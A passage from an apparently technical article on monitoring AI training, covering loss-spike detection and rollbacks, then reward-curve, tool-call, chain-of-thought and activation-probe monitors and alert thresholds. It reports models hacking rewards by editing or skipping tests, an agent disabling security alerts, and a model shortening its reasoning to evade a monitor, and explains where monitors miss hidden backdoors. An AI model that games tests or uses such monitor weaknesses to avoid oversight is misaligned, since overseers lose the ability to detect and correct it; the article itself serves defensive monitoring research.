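| 13 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 2.16 | 2.06 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 2.60 | 2.06 | 0.04 | 9.1 |

The alert at step 8 is false, and the alert at step 16 comes six steps after the trouble began. The loss at step 13 is the same as at step 8, but its z is only 2.4 because the baseline by then includes part of the climb. Once a steady climb fills this window, z stays at about 1.3 however steep the climb is. A longer window would help. *K2-V2* uses a window of 1% of the whole run, which would easily catch this climb but could still miss one that lasted tens of thousands of steps.

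The engineers used this score to count spikes afterwards. Their live monitor used a simpler rule, which raised an alert when every loss in a short window exceeded one threshold and at least one exceeded a higher threshold. On the invented series, a rule that requires three losses in a row above 2.05, at least one of them above 2.10, raises no alert for the legal documents but raises one at step 14. The thresholds are fixed, so engineers have to reset them when the normal loss changes.

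### What operators did in three well-known runs

Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 chips and published the team's logbook along with the model. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. They also lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training. They tried replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

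*COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 spikes in the training of PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights, while Molybog and colleagues report dozens. According to the latter, Google's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. It also did not return when they later gave the model the skipped batches, so the spike depended on both the data and the point in training at which the model saw it.

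By 2024, Meta had automated most of the recovery from crashes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, which is about one unexpected interruption every three hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count |
|---|---|
| Chip faults, including chip memory | 268 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
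| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 30 |

The chip faults, which include six cases of silent data corruption, make up 64% of the unexpected interruptions by these counts, although the report's own figure is 58.7%. Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant manual work, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The team also saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene because of a divergence. OPT needed 35 manual restarts with about one-sixteenth as many chips. That is a large difference, although manual restarts are not quite the same measure as Meta's "significant manual intervention".

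### How much automation has replaced manual work

Many automated methods for handling spikes try to prevent them. *ZClip* (2025) replaces the fixed clipping limit with one based on a running z-score of the gradient norm. This eliminated spikes in models with a billion weights at ordinary learning rates. The method has not been tested on larger models, but fixed clipping is not enough for them, since the 375-billion-weight model had many spikes despite a clipping limit of 1.

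Changes to the model or optimiser address the cause of spikes more directly. Bai and colleagues reduced the number of spikes by lowering β, which makes v respond sooner. Chen and colleagues found that short spikes became much rarer when the layers that rescale activations had adjustable weights. They prevented time-bomb spikes by computing the last layer in higher precision or by training that layer with a simpler optimiser than Adam.

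Other methods respond to a spike once it has begun. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on a model with 300 billion weights, describes a system that skips the affected update and randomly returns its data to later batches. Benchmark results improved more consistently with this system, but the developers still found it hard to eliminate spikes completely. In the small models that Chen and colleagues tested, skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Skipping may therefore delay spikes without making the run more stable.

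Sometimes the data is at fault. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to passages such as a single token repeated throughout. Duplicated text also caused 16 downward spikes in each training phase, which a rule that flags only high losses would miss. The team left the duplicates in and continued training because removing them was difficult.

*K2-Horizon* gives the most detailed record of automatic recovery. A monitor checks the largest model's recent losses every 30 minutes. It notifies the engineers of mild trouble and restarts the run from a checkpoint if ten losses in a row are above 0.97 and one of them is above 1.2. The table counts a return to a checkpoint as a rollback only if it rewound the run by more than 250 steps, the usual gap between checkpoints. It omits spikes in stretches of training that the engineers later discarded.

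| Weights (billions) | Steps | Spikes | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600,000 | 65 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 | 450,000 | 154 | 40 | 4,217 |

All of these runs had spikes, but the 3.7-billion-weight model had 225 and needed only one rollback. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the 7-billion-weight model needed the most rollbacks.

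Automatic restarts could also get stuck. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run went back to step 199,500. In five of the next six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked there again. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes followed. The run then restarted more than 40 times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The engineers had set no limit on restarts because repeated failure at one step is a sign that a person needs to choose an earlier checkpoint.

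Software now handles most crashes, but people still have to deal with long or recurring spikes. Predicting spikes might reduce that work. Bai and colleagues measure the curvature in the direction of the gradient and compare it with the overshooting limit. In a model with about 10 million weights, this measure matched all seven spikes. But the version that matched them filters out noise by also using the measurement from the following step, so it confirms a spike more than it forecasts one. It also takes a lot of computation, and they tested it only on models with up to 187 million weights.

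### Rolling back or waiting

Rolling back at every spike wastes computing, because most spikes heal by themselves. Waiting also wastes computing if the spike turns out to be a divergence. Suppose a rollback costs R steps of work, a spike has probability q of healing, and the operator can wait w steps before deciding. Rolling back at once always costs R. Waiting costs nothing if the spike heals and R + w if it does not, or (1 − q)(R + w) on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

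w < R × q / (1 − q)

If a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, rolling back to the latest one loses 125 steps on average. If relaunching the job takes as long as another 25 steps, R is 150. It is then worth waiting up to 1,350 steps for a spike to recover on its own if 90% of spikes do, but only up to 150 steps if half do.

The longer a spike lasts, the less likely it is to heal, so q falls while the operator waits. This is a good reason to judge spikes by their width, as *K2-V2* recommends, and to roll back automatically only for wide ones. But the formula assumes that a healed spike leaves no damage and that the first rollback works. The repeated failures near step 199,500 show that the second assumption can be badly wrong.

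Even so, the deepest rollback of the 375-billion-weight model discarded less than 1% of its training steps. An undetected divergence can waste all the training that follows, so it is reasonable to accept a few needless rollbacks, as long as the team keeps enough old checkpoints to go back to.

### What healthy numbers can hide

A model can get worse at a task without any sign in the loss. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* dropped about 28 percentage points on a general knowledge test and 15 on a school mathematics test, though the loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next test. The engineers noticed the drops only because they tested checkpoints regularly.

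Bad behaviour can be even less visible, because learning it may lower the loss. A model that learns to imitate the insecure code or false medical advice in its training text predicts that text better. Gradients can also look normal while a model is reward hacking.

The loss is also an average over a huge number of tokens, so a large change on a few of them barely affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from documents that an attacker planted to teach the model a backdoor. If the model learns these documents thoroughly, its loss on their tokens might fall from 5 to 0.1. The average loss would then fall by only about 0.0005, which is a twentieth of the ordinary wobble in the invented series, and engineers want the loss to fall anyway.

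## Signs of misbehaviour in reasoning, actions and internal activity

The loss and the gradient norm show whether a model is learning, but not what it is learning to do. During reinforcement learning and in use, a monitor can look for misbehaviour in the reward, the tool calls, the chain of thought, the internal activations and the logs of the computers involved. These signals vary widely in the resources they take to monitor and in how early they reveal a problem.

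### Reward curves

The training program already records the average reward at every step, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. But honest and dishonest successes both raise the average, so it can rise while honest success falls.

Rerunning the original tests separates genuine solutions from those that pass only because the model changed the tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, did this at OpenAI with a model that could edit its tests but had been told not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. The share of cheating solutions rose steadily during training.

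This check needs only a second test run, but it misses other kinds of cheating, such as a program that contains the expected answers. It also runs after the attempt is over, and a trend in the average takes many attempts to appear.

### Tool calls and system logs

A monitor can check a tool call before the software carries it out. A rule that looks for forbidden commands is fast and uses almost no compute. A second language model can evaluate each call in context, but it uses more compute and delays the agent if calls have to wait for its result.

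Tool calls show what an agent does but often not why, and a harmful call can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of an agent planting a bug in 10,000 lines of new code. Someone who had only the code might never find the bug.

Network and system logs record connections, log-ins and file access regardless of what the model writes about them. If a training environment should have no internet access, a very simple rule can trigger an alert for any outside connection. The alert can come within seconds, but only after the connection has happened. The main difficulties are storing the logs and working out which agent caused each entry.

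Misbehaviour that uses permitted routes looks normal in logs. If the garden shop's agent emailed the customer list to a stranger, the mail server would record an ordinary email. Logs are therefore more useful alongside a transcript of the agent's work. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI compares logs with transcripts in its sensitive workloads before deciding whether to alert a person.

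An agent with enough access can also interfere with monitoring, even unintentionally. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. The company recommends storing transcripts where nobody can change them, according to The Indian Express.

### Reading the chain of thought

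A model's chain of thought can show intentions that its tool calls and logs don't. Baker and colleagues tested how much this helps while training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. They used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the monitor and prompted it to look for signs of cheating. One version of the monitor received only the tool calls and final outputs, while the other also received the chain of thought.

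During training, the model found two cheats that worked in almost every environment. One exploited a bug to exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could later find nearly every case with a text search and check how many the monitors had flagged.

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
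|---|---|---|
| Recall, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both cheats | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 81% | 77% |

Adding the reasoning cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. Both monitors were probably more precise than the table shows, because the researchers counted an alert as correct only if it pointed to one of the two cheats, and the monitors also flagged other real cheats. For example, the model wrote empty placeholder functions where the tests were thin, and it extracted reference solutions from files that someone had forgotten to delete.

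The recall figures cover only two simple, very common cheats. Baker and colleagues found few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched systematically. The monitor gave them little extra warning of the two common cheats. They noticed the early exits themselves at the same time the monitor flagged them, and they thought they would soon have noticed the skipped tests too. The monitor probably helped more with rarer cheats, which a person reading a handful of attempts could easily miss.

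A reasoning monitor needs a second language model to read everything the first one writes, and it can't raise an alert until the relevant text exists. It also tends to run at intervals. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI checks its most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which could still leave an agent time to do a lot between checks.

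### Measuring how much a monitor can learn

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that reasons openly in French is not monitorable by a monitor that knows no French.

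They score it with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

The garden shop's monitor, with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%, would score about 0.71. A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 0. The score does not depend on the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, an operator cannot tell from the score how many alerts will be false.

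To calculate the score, researchers need to know what the agent really did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test for this:

- In an intervention test, they change the input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent.
- In a process test, they use problems that have only a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
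- In an outcome test, they use tasks in which the result reveals the behaviour. If a programming task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have cheated.

Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can be sure why the agent gave a particular answer. Suppose an agent picks option D on a four-option question 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that the answer is D. Up to 25 of every 85 D answers given with the hint would have happened anyway, so at least 60, or about 71%, must be due to the hint. The monitor therefore receives the maximum recall score if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers given with the hint.

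OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 monitorability evaluations in 24 environments. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A monitor that received only the reasoning did much better than one that received only actions and answers. A monitor that received everything usually did best.

Monitorability was very low in two tests. In one, the agent's tools were broken, and it sometimes claimed to have finished the work anyway. A lie like that takes no planning, so the reasoning may show no trace of it. The other tested whether the agent sided with users to please them when it judged their personal disputes.

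False positives were the main reason for low scores in the other outcome tests. Some of these were labelling problems. Monitors flagged agents that had tried and failed to sabotage a task, but the labels counted those attempts as harmless. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false positives in ordinary use but did not test this.

Developers can use more computing to make models easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, and can nearly match its performance, but uses more computing overall. They call this extra computing a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", also helped, though reading only its new answer helped less than reading its new reasoning.

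In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well, but the researchers warn that these ratings do not replace tests with a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring.

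### When a model can control its reasoning

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model can't reshape it on purpose, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In early 2026, models mostly couldn't. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities built a set of more than 14,000 tasks to measure this ability. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI welcomed this weakness in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

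In the forum discussion *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a reader asked how the company tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. Someone who appeared to work at OpenAI replied that a model would first have to think up such an attack, and that the monitor would probably catch the planning because the models seemed unable to control their reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, considerably weakens that argument. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported OpenAI's own measurements from more than 13,000 tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the GPT-5.4 result because they cover shorter chains of thought, of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

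| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI told Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning. Astra became even harder to monitor when the researchers instructed it to evade the monitor.

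In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra produced about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of correct flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. The drop could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as much. The second explanation is hard to rule out because monitorability is falling.

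OpenAI had found little loss of monitorability in two earlier large reinforcement learning runs, and even some improvement in their first steps. Astra's results show that the signal can still weaken from one model to the next. They do not directly contradict OpenAI's finding, because the ability to change reasoning on request differs from a tendency to hide misbehaviour. The signal could also disappear if models stop reasoning in text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that models which reason in internal numbers would leave monitors much less to read.

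### Activation probes

Activations exist whether or not a model writes down its reasoning, and OpenAI is looking into them as an alternative to the chain of thought. To train a simple activation probe, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless behaviour and label them. They run the model on each example and save the activations from one of its layers as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that the following score is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the others:

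score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a probe reads three activations, with weights 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −2. For activations of 2, 1 and 3, the sum with the constant included is 2.7 and the score is 0.94. For activations of 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12. A real probe typically reads thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. The probe's weights are separate from the model's, so training the probe does not change the model.

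In use, the program calculates a new score as the model processes each token. If the probe reads 5,000 activations, each score takes 5,000 multiplications, while a model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion to produce each token. The score is also available almost immediately, so a probe could flag a tool call before the model has finished writing it.

Scoring every token creates many chances for a false alert. If the score wrongly crossed the threshold on one token in 10,000 and these errors were independent, a harmless session of 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one false alert. Averaging the score over a stretch of tokens avoids many of these errors, but it delays the alert slightly and may hide a brief warning sign.

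A score also doesn't tell the operator why the probe gave it, so a person or another model still has to read the transcript. And a probe may fail on misbehaviour unlike its training examples. OpenAI was still evaluating this in October, according to Diario TI. By then, OpenAI was skipping the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and sending them straight to a language model for review, NDTV Profit reported.

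Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have both tested probes for protecting products in use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares their systems, in which a probe screens everything and a language model checks suspicious cases. Anthropic's probes read every layer and judge the user's message together with the model's answer. They look for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and testers found them hard to get past. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, judge only the user's message, and look for help with cyberattacks.

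In Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) still beat every method more than 1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Both systems also target users who misuse a model, so they offer little evidence about a model that misbehaves on its own, or about whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade a probe.

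OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for monitored inference (running a model), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The estimate covers classifiers that read every token and automated investigators that examine tool calls and reasoning. The investigators probably account for most of the added computing, since probes need so little.

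### Counting flags across training steps

A single flag may call for a quick look at one attempt. Tracking the number of flags over time can also show how training is changing the model. OpenAI tracks flags for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the model's developers intend, across the steps of its reinforcement learning runs. It uses these flags to investigate the causes of bad behaviour and help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

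Suppose a monitor checks 2,000 attempts at each checkpoint and flags 10 at one and 26 at the next. If the true rate had stayed the same, the count would normally vary by about 3 (the square root of 10), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The real increase is bigger than it looks, because some of the flags are false. If F is the share of attempts that the monitor flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, the share of attempts that really are bad, p, is:

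p = (F − f) / (r − f)

If the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is about 0.1% at the first checkpoint and about 1% at the second. That is about a ninefold rise, although the flag rate rose only 2.6 times.

The team then has to find out where the new flags come from. If they all come from one environment, the likely cause is a bug that engineers can fix while the rest of the run continues. If they are spread across many unrelated tasks, the model may have learned a general habit, and the case for pausing the run is stronger. Even a single attempt to break out of an isolated environment could justify a pause.

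The two common cheats each spread quickly because training rewarded them. After Baker and colleagues fixed the environment bug that allowed each cheat and continued the run, its use dropped sharply.

Higher recall helps a team detect rare problems sooner. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct flag, the team needs to monitor about 3 / (p × r) attempts, where p is the fraction of attempts that contain the behaviour and r is the monitor's recall. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the team needs to monitor about 50,000 attempts at 60% recall, but only about 32,000 at 95%. Baker's monitors had 60% recall without access to the model's reasoning and 95% with it, although recall for rare behaviour could be very different.

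The number of flags can also change because the tasks have changed. OpenAI warns that changes in users, tasks and settings make it hard to compare models, so it also runs different models on the same fixed set of past conversations. It makes sense to do this when comparing checkpoints too. The monitor can also get worse as the model changes, so that it raises fewer flags even if the model's behaviour hasn't improved. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, which should help to distinguish a worse monitor from a better-behaved model.

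### Keeping flags out of the reward

A common objection to monitoring is that it changes what it is meant to observe. This is a real risk during training, where Baker and colleagues found that penalising flagged reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving.

When a monitor flags an attempt, developers should leave its reward unchanged and send the flag to people who can fix the environment, investigate or stop the run. Developers can still penalise cheating that shows in the model's actions. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended adjusting graders, the automated systems that score a model's attempts, to penalise exploits. It also recommended keeping the model's reasoning hidden from graders, The Indian Express reported.

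Companies may also feel pressure to train the reasoning for other goals. For example, a company that shows the reasoning to users may want it to be polite and free of dangerous information. OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a summary for users, so that the original reasoning can stay unedited.

A monitor can still influence training even when its flags are kept out of the reward. If engineers fix only the bugs behind the cheats it detects, the cheats it can't detect may still earn rewards. Baker and colleagues thought this could slightly favour undetectable cheats, but they had found no evidence of it. Fixing the bugs still seems much better than leaving them in place.

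If a model behaves differently because it knows about the monitor, its behaviour under monitoring also gives less assurance about what it would do unmonitored. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treated whether this happens as an open question in 2025, and Astra's shorter reasoning suggests that it can. However, the monitor may still prevent harm if the model avoids misbehaving because of it.

### Reasoning that graders scored by accident

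Keeping monitoring separate from reward is hard in practice. OpenAI built an automated system to detect training on chains of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, graders had received the chains of thought along with the rest of the transcript. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI published an investigation and shared an early draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI argued that the mistake had done little damage, mainly because giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

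Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused. But the comparison of graders was coarse, because two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of attempts anyway, which could hide a 1% effect of letting a grader see the reasoning.

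Monitorability scores could also miss a change in something that a model rarely mentions. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored. Those cases would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in every million (the review gives 150). A change in them would barely move an average score. The reviewer put the probability that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful.

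OpenAI had also run experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved a larger number of affected attempts than any released model had, and they did not substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but pointed out that others might change more quickly.

Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale. During the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, graders could see the model's reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* blamed the company's procedures, although it noted that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its case for safety. The article, published before OpenAI disclosed its own mistake, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding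 the problem.

An automated check can prevent this mistake, but reasoning can become less readable in other ways. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on the older models' flaws, and rewarding good final answers can also change the reasoning behind them. The reviewer suspected that either could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

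## How sensitive an alert should be

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a probe score, a z-score or a language model's rating of suspicion triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more real problems but flags more harmless cases. The best choice depends on how common real problems are, how bad each kind of mistake is, how many alerts people can review, and how long they can safely wait for more evidence.

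### Two overlapping sets of scores

Engineers use signal detection theory to separate signals from noise in electronic equipment, and psychologists have applied it to human perception. In this theory, harmless and harmful cases produce overlapping ranges of scores.

Suppose a monitor gives every agent session a suspicion score. Scores for harmless sessions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for sessions with a serious problem follow one with an average of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 1.24. Recall is the share of problem sessions that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that do. At a threshold of 2.33, recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 1%. At 3.72, they are 70% and 0.01%. Moving the threshold raises both or lowers both. To improve one without worsening the other, the monitor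 needs a better signal, which would move the curves further apart.

Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is an almost perfect 0.997 for this invented monitor. But that area covers every threshold, including many that would flag a tenth or half of all harmless sessions. An operator who watches many sessions can use only the far left of the curve, where the false positive rate is tiny.

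A high AUROC can hide poor performance at a low false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested how well activation probes predict whether an agent will obey a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases and so classes the test as too small, but a probe that worked well at this threshold would be unlikely to miss all 38.

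### Ten bad sessions in a million

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them contain a serious problem. The table shows the hypothetical monitor's results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts a day | Real problems caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 10,009 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 3.09 | 85% | 0.1% | 1,008 | 8.5 | 0.8% |
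| 3.72 | 70% | 0.01% | 107 | 7 | 6.5% |
| 4.26 | 53% | 0.001% | 15 | 5.3 | 35% |

At the first threshold, which has a false positive rate of 1%, only about one alert in 1,000 is real. Raising the threshold to 3.72 removes 99% of the alerts but misses another 2.5 real problems a day. To catch those problems, people would have to review about 9,900 more alerts a day, or roughly 4,000 for each one.

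With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the formula is:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If the behavior a monitor looks for is rare, true alerts will be rare too, even if the monitor catches every case. Most alerts will therefore be false unless the false-positive rate is about as low as the behavior's base rate. People tend to overlook this and judge a test by its error rate alone, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

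Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that logged 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even a detector that caught both would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alerts to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alerts a day, and only about 2% of alerts would be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the argument still held, and that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low the false positive rate needs to be.

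The base rate can be much higher during training. If a model hacks its reward in half of its attempts, about 99% of the alerts at the loosest threshold in the table will be real. An operator therefore can't judge a monitor's precision from tests in which half the cases are harmful, as they often are in research.

### Weighing a false alert against a miss

Low precision alone isn't enough reason to raise the threshold. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports far more false positives than expected when looking for attackers' commands among ordinary ones, but still favors having analysts sift through them over missing real attacks. Whether that is sensible depends on how much time the false positives take to review and how much harm a missed attack could do.

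Let p be the probability that a session contains a real problem. If a false alert costs C_false, raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. If a missed problem costs C_miss, staying silent costs p × C_miss on average. Raising an alert is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

or, after rearranging,

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs $50 and a missed incident costs $500,000, an alert is worth raising when the probability of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. This means raising alerts about some sessions that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

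At these costs, the loosest threshold in the table is better than the stricter one at 3.72. The loosest costs about $500,000 a day in false alerts and $250,000 in missed problems, while the stricter one costs only $5,000 in false alerts but $1.5 million in missed problems. The cheapest threshold is about 2.64, which gives around 4,150 alerts and costs about $615,000 a day in total. About one in 450 of those alerts is real. The 1 in 10,000 figure applies only to sessions right at the threshold, the least suspicious ones that still get an alert.

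The rule only works with a real probability, which a monitor's score may not be. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions gives a new session a 99% probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. In the company's traffic, the odds that any given session is harmful are about 1 to 100,000, instead of the 1 to 1 in training. The corrected odds are therefore 99 to 100,000, a probability of about 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times the cutoff.

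The costs can also vary from case to case, just as the bank's loss depends on the size of the payment. If an agent can only read public web pages and a missed problem would cost $5,000, the cutoff rises to about 1 in 100. The cutoff should be much lower for an agent that can transfer money.

### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule applies to each alert separately, which makes sense only if someone is always free to review it. If a review takes half an hour, 4,150 alerts a day would require about 260 people working eight hours each.

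With fewer people, every alert also delays the ones behind it. Suppose a team can review up to 10 alerts an hour and the alerts arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from an alert to the end of its review is 1 / (10 − a) hours, where a is the number of alerts an hour. This is 12 minutes with 5 alerts an hour, one hour with 9, and ten hours with 9.9. Above 10, the backlog grows without limit. Going from one alert an hour to two adds about 8 minutes to the total waiting and review time for each hour's alerts, while going from eight to nine adds five hours. The $50 covers only the reviewer's time. A false alert also delays other reviews, and that delay rises steeply as the team gets busier, which is especially harmful if a real problem is waiting in the queue.

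If the company can review only 107 alerts a day, it has to raise the threshold to 3.72. A session at that threshold has about a 1 in 140 chance of containing a real problem. Any further false alert would take the place of a session like that, giving up a 1 in 140 chance of preventing a $500,000 loss. The false alert therefore costs about $3,600, more than 70 times the original estimate. The cost rule gives the right threshold again with the new figure, but the company can calculate that cost only once it knows how many alerts its staff can handle.

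Starting with a review budget is simpler in practice. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) let a monitor flag at most 10% of harmless sessions and look for the highest recall under that limit. For the company with a million sessions, this would mean 100,000 false alerts a day. Good recall at that limit is weak evidence of how well a monitor would do with 107 alerts.

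Another way to keep to a budget is to review a fixed number of the day's highest-scoring sessions. But nobody knows which sessions those are until the day is over, so live alerts need a threshold based on earlier days. A fixed number also wastes effort on quiet days and is too small on a day when an attacker causes hundreds of real problems.

### Waiting for more evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies policies of waiting before responding to signals, since acting on every signal is wasteful when most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting helps if a problem continues, because several weak signals together can be stronger evidence than one striking signal.

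A standard way to combine them is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence that a process has changed:

S ← max(0, S + e)

The evidence e is the logarithm of how many times more probable the latest value would be after the change than before it. If the change is an increase of one standard deviation and the values follow a bell curve, e is the value's z-score minus 0.5. The monitor raises an alert when S reaches a threshold. S never goes below zero, so a long healthy period can't lower it enough to hide a later problem.

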